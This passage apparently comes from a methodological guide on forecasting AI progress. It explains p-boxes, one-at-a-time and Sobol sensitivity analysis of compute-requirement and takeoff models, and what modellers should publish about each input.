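| Between 10^28 and 10^32 | 10% to 50% |
| Between 10^32 and 10^36 | 50% to 90% |
| Above 10^36 | 90% to 100% |

The probability that the requirement exceeds 10^38 FLOP is therefore between 0 and 10%. All three families are consistent with the forecaster's estimates, and so is a distribution with 10% of its probability at 10^60 FLOP.

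Truncation at 10^29 FLOP complicates the calculation slightly, because the probability below that point is itself unknown. If F is the cumulative probability at a given power of ten, the chance of an arrival within two years is

```
( F(31) − F(29) ) / ( 1 − F(29) )

smallest:   F(31) = F(29)                   0
largest:    F(29) = 10%, F(31) = 50%        0.4 / 0.9 = 44%
```

| Result | Range across the three families | Range in the p-box |
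|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 3.4 to 4.0 years | 3 to 7 years |
| Arrival within two years | 22% to 25% | 0 to 44% |
| Arrival after eight years | 0 to 7.9% | 0 to 20% |

Many of the curves in the box are strange, with all their probability in a few spikes. Ruling those out can help, but even if the distribution has a single peak, the chance of a requirement above 10^38 FLOP can be almost 10%, because the tail can be very thin and very long. Adding a maximum of 10^41 FLOP lowers the highest possible chance to 6%.

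A p-box is also useful when the modeller is sure of the distribution family but not of its parameters. For a lognormal, Ferson and colleagues show that the p-box's limits come from the four combinations of the lowest and highest mean and standard deviation. If the median requirement is between 10^31 and 10^33 FLOP and the standard deviation is between 2.3 and 3.9 orders of magnitude, the chance of exceeding 10^38 FLOP is between 0.1% and 10%, which is nearly as wide as the range when no family is assumed.

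An analyst can carry p-boxes through a model using methods for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them. These methods either assume that the inputs are independent or allow for every possible dependence, but they can't use a known correlation. The ranges also widen quickly. If the growth rate in the example could be anything from 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude a year, the median wait is between 3 and 14 years.

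Some forecasters think it is more honest to report a range like this than a single number. In *what would your preferred state of the timelines discourse be?*, an online exchange about the AI 2027 forecasts, one participant trusts an intuition that a median of 2060 for advanced AI is unreasonable compared with 2030. But they would report the whole range for numbers as close as 40 and 50 instead of choosing one.

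A range of 0 to 44% is too wide for most users to act on. A p-box is more useful for testing whether a specific claim depends on the distribution family. The claim that the median wait is at most seven years follows from the three quantiles, the truncation and the growth rate, so it holds whichever family is used. The claim that the chance of waiting more than eight years is below 10% depends on the family, so whoever makes it should justify the tail they assumed.

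### Ranking the inputs by influence

A model with dozens of inputs needs a way to decide which distributions deserve this much attention. Davidson moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while keeping the others fixed. The inputs that most affected the speed of takeoff were, in order:

1. the training compute needed for full automation
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much progress suffers when more researchers work in parallel
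4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. how far longer thinking time can substitute for more training

Epoch AI, which programmed the model, called this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Changing one input at a time misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together. *Measured from the feed* (2026), which estimates the environmental cost of AI video, acknowledges this problem in its own ranking. The ranking of inputs also depends on which output is being forecast. If the requirement for full automation is fixed, a narrower gap makes takeoff faster but delays full automation, because weaker systems help less along the way.

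Variance-based measures, usually called Sobol indices, change all the inputs at once. The first-order index of an input x is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned x exactly:

```
S(x) = Var( E[Y | x] ) / Var(Y)
```

Here E[Y | x] is the average output when x has a given value. The first toy model has three possible requirements and two growth rates, which give six possible waits of 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 and 12 years, with a variance of 10.7. The average wait is 3, 6 or 9 years depending on the requirement, and these averages have a variance of 6, so the index of the requirement is 6 / 10.7, or 56%.

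| Output | Requirement | Growth rate | Both together only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Waiting time, if the highest requirement is 10^37 | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Whether the milestone arrives within five years | 67% | 11% | 22% |

The last column is the variance left over after adding the two indices, which comes from the interaction between the inputs. Growth looks important for the waiting time but matters much less for the five-year question. Raising the highest requirement from 10^33 to 10^37 increases the requirement's influence on the waiting time but has no effect on the five-year question, because even 10^33 takes more than five years to reach. So a ranking of the inputs is valid only for the output and input distributions used to calculate it.

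Tadepalli used these indices to find out what determines whether an intelligence explosion happens, which it did in 49% of 200,000 draws:

| Input | Family | First-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | Lognormal | 45% |
| Growth in research input | Log-uniform | 11% |
| How common long research tasks are | Log-uniform | 2% |
| How well progress on some tasks makes up for others | Uniform | 2% |
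| Software's share of time-horizon growth | Uniform | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | Lognormal | 0% |

Learning the values of the other five inputs would remove 24% of the variance, and another 31% depends on how efficiency growth combines with those inputs. None of the draws from the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those from the fastest fifth. Tadepalli concludes that better measurements of efficiency would be the most valuable evidence. Tadepalli also warns that 49% is the share of draws that produced an explosion, using ranges chosen to span the published estimates, and is not the probability of an explosion.

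The time horizon's index is near zero because its distribution is narrow and the condition it affects usually holds by a wide margin, so the index doesn't show that the time horizon's growth is irrelevant to AI progress. If the narrow range is wrong, the index will be wrong too. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites a case in which, unlike in the benzene study, changing the input distributions reordered the indices. A companion paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018), develops a method for measuring how sensitive the indices are to such changes. A simpler precaution is to recalculate the ranking after widening the distribution of every input that had a low index.

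Correlated inputs cause another problem, because the standard calculation assumes independence. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use AI models, reports a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48 for one metric. The total index adds interactions to the first-order effect, so it can't be smaller when inputs are independent. The likely cause was a correlation of only −0.30 with another metric. In a model with strong correlations like Davidson's, it is safer to fix a group of related inputs together and see how much the output's spread shrinks.

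### What to publish about each input

Readers can repeat most of these tests themselves if the modeller publishes enough detail. Tadepalli gives a baseline, a range, a family and a source for each input, along with the code. A fuller entry for the running example might look like this, with requirements in powers of ten:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | FLOP in the smallest training run that would reach the milestone with this year's algorithms |
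| Stated beliefs | 10th percentile 28, 90th percentile 36, from one forecaster's judgement |
| Scale and family | Lognormal, chosen for convenience and not because of a known mechanism |
| Changes after fitting | Truncated at 29, which removed 17% of the probability |
| Quantiles in the model (1%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 99%) | 29.1, 29.9, 32.7, 36.3, 39.5 |
| Probability of "never" | 0 |
| Dependence | Independent of the growth rate |
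| Effect of other families | Median wait 3.4 to 4.0 years; chance of more than eight years 0 to 7.9% |
| Effect of other intervals | Median wait 3.3 to 4.8 years; chance of more than eight years 1.8% to 18% |

The program uses the quantiles in the model, which are easy to leave out of a report. Here the 10th percentile is almost two orders of magnitude above the one the forecaster stated, and a reader who saw only the original interval would not know that. Percentiles are also better to report than the lowest and highest draws. *Measured from the feed* reports those draws alongside its medians, but notes that each is a single extreme sample. With an unbounded distribution, the extremes keep moving outwards as the number of draws increases.
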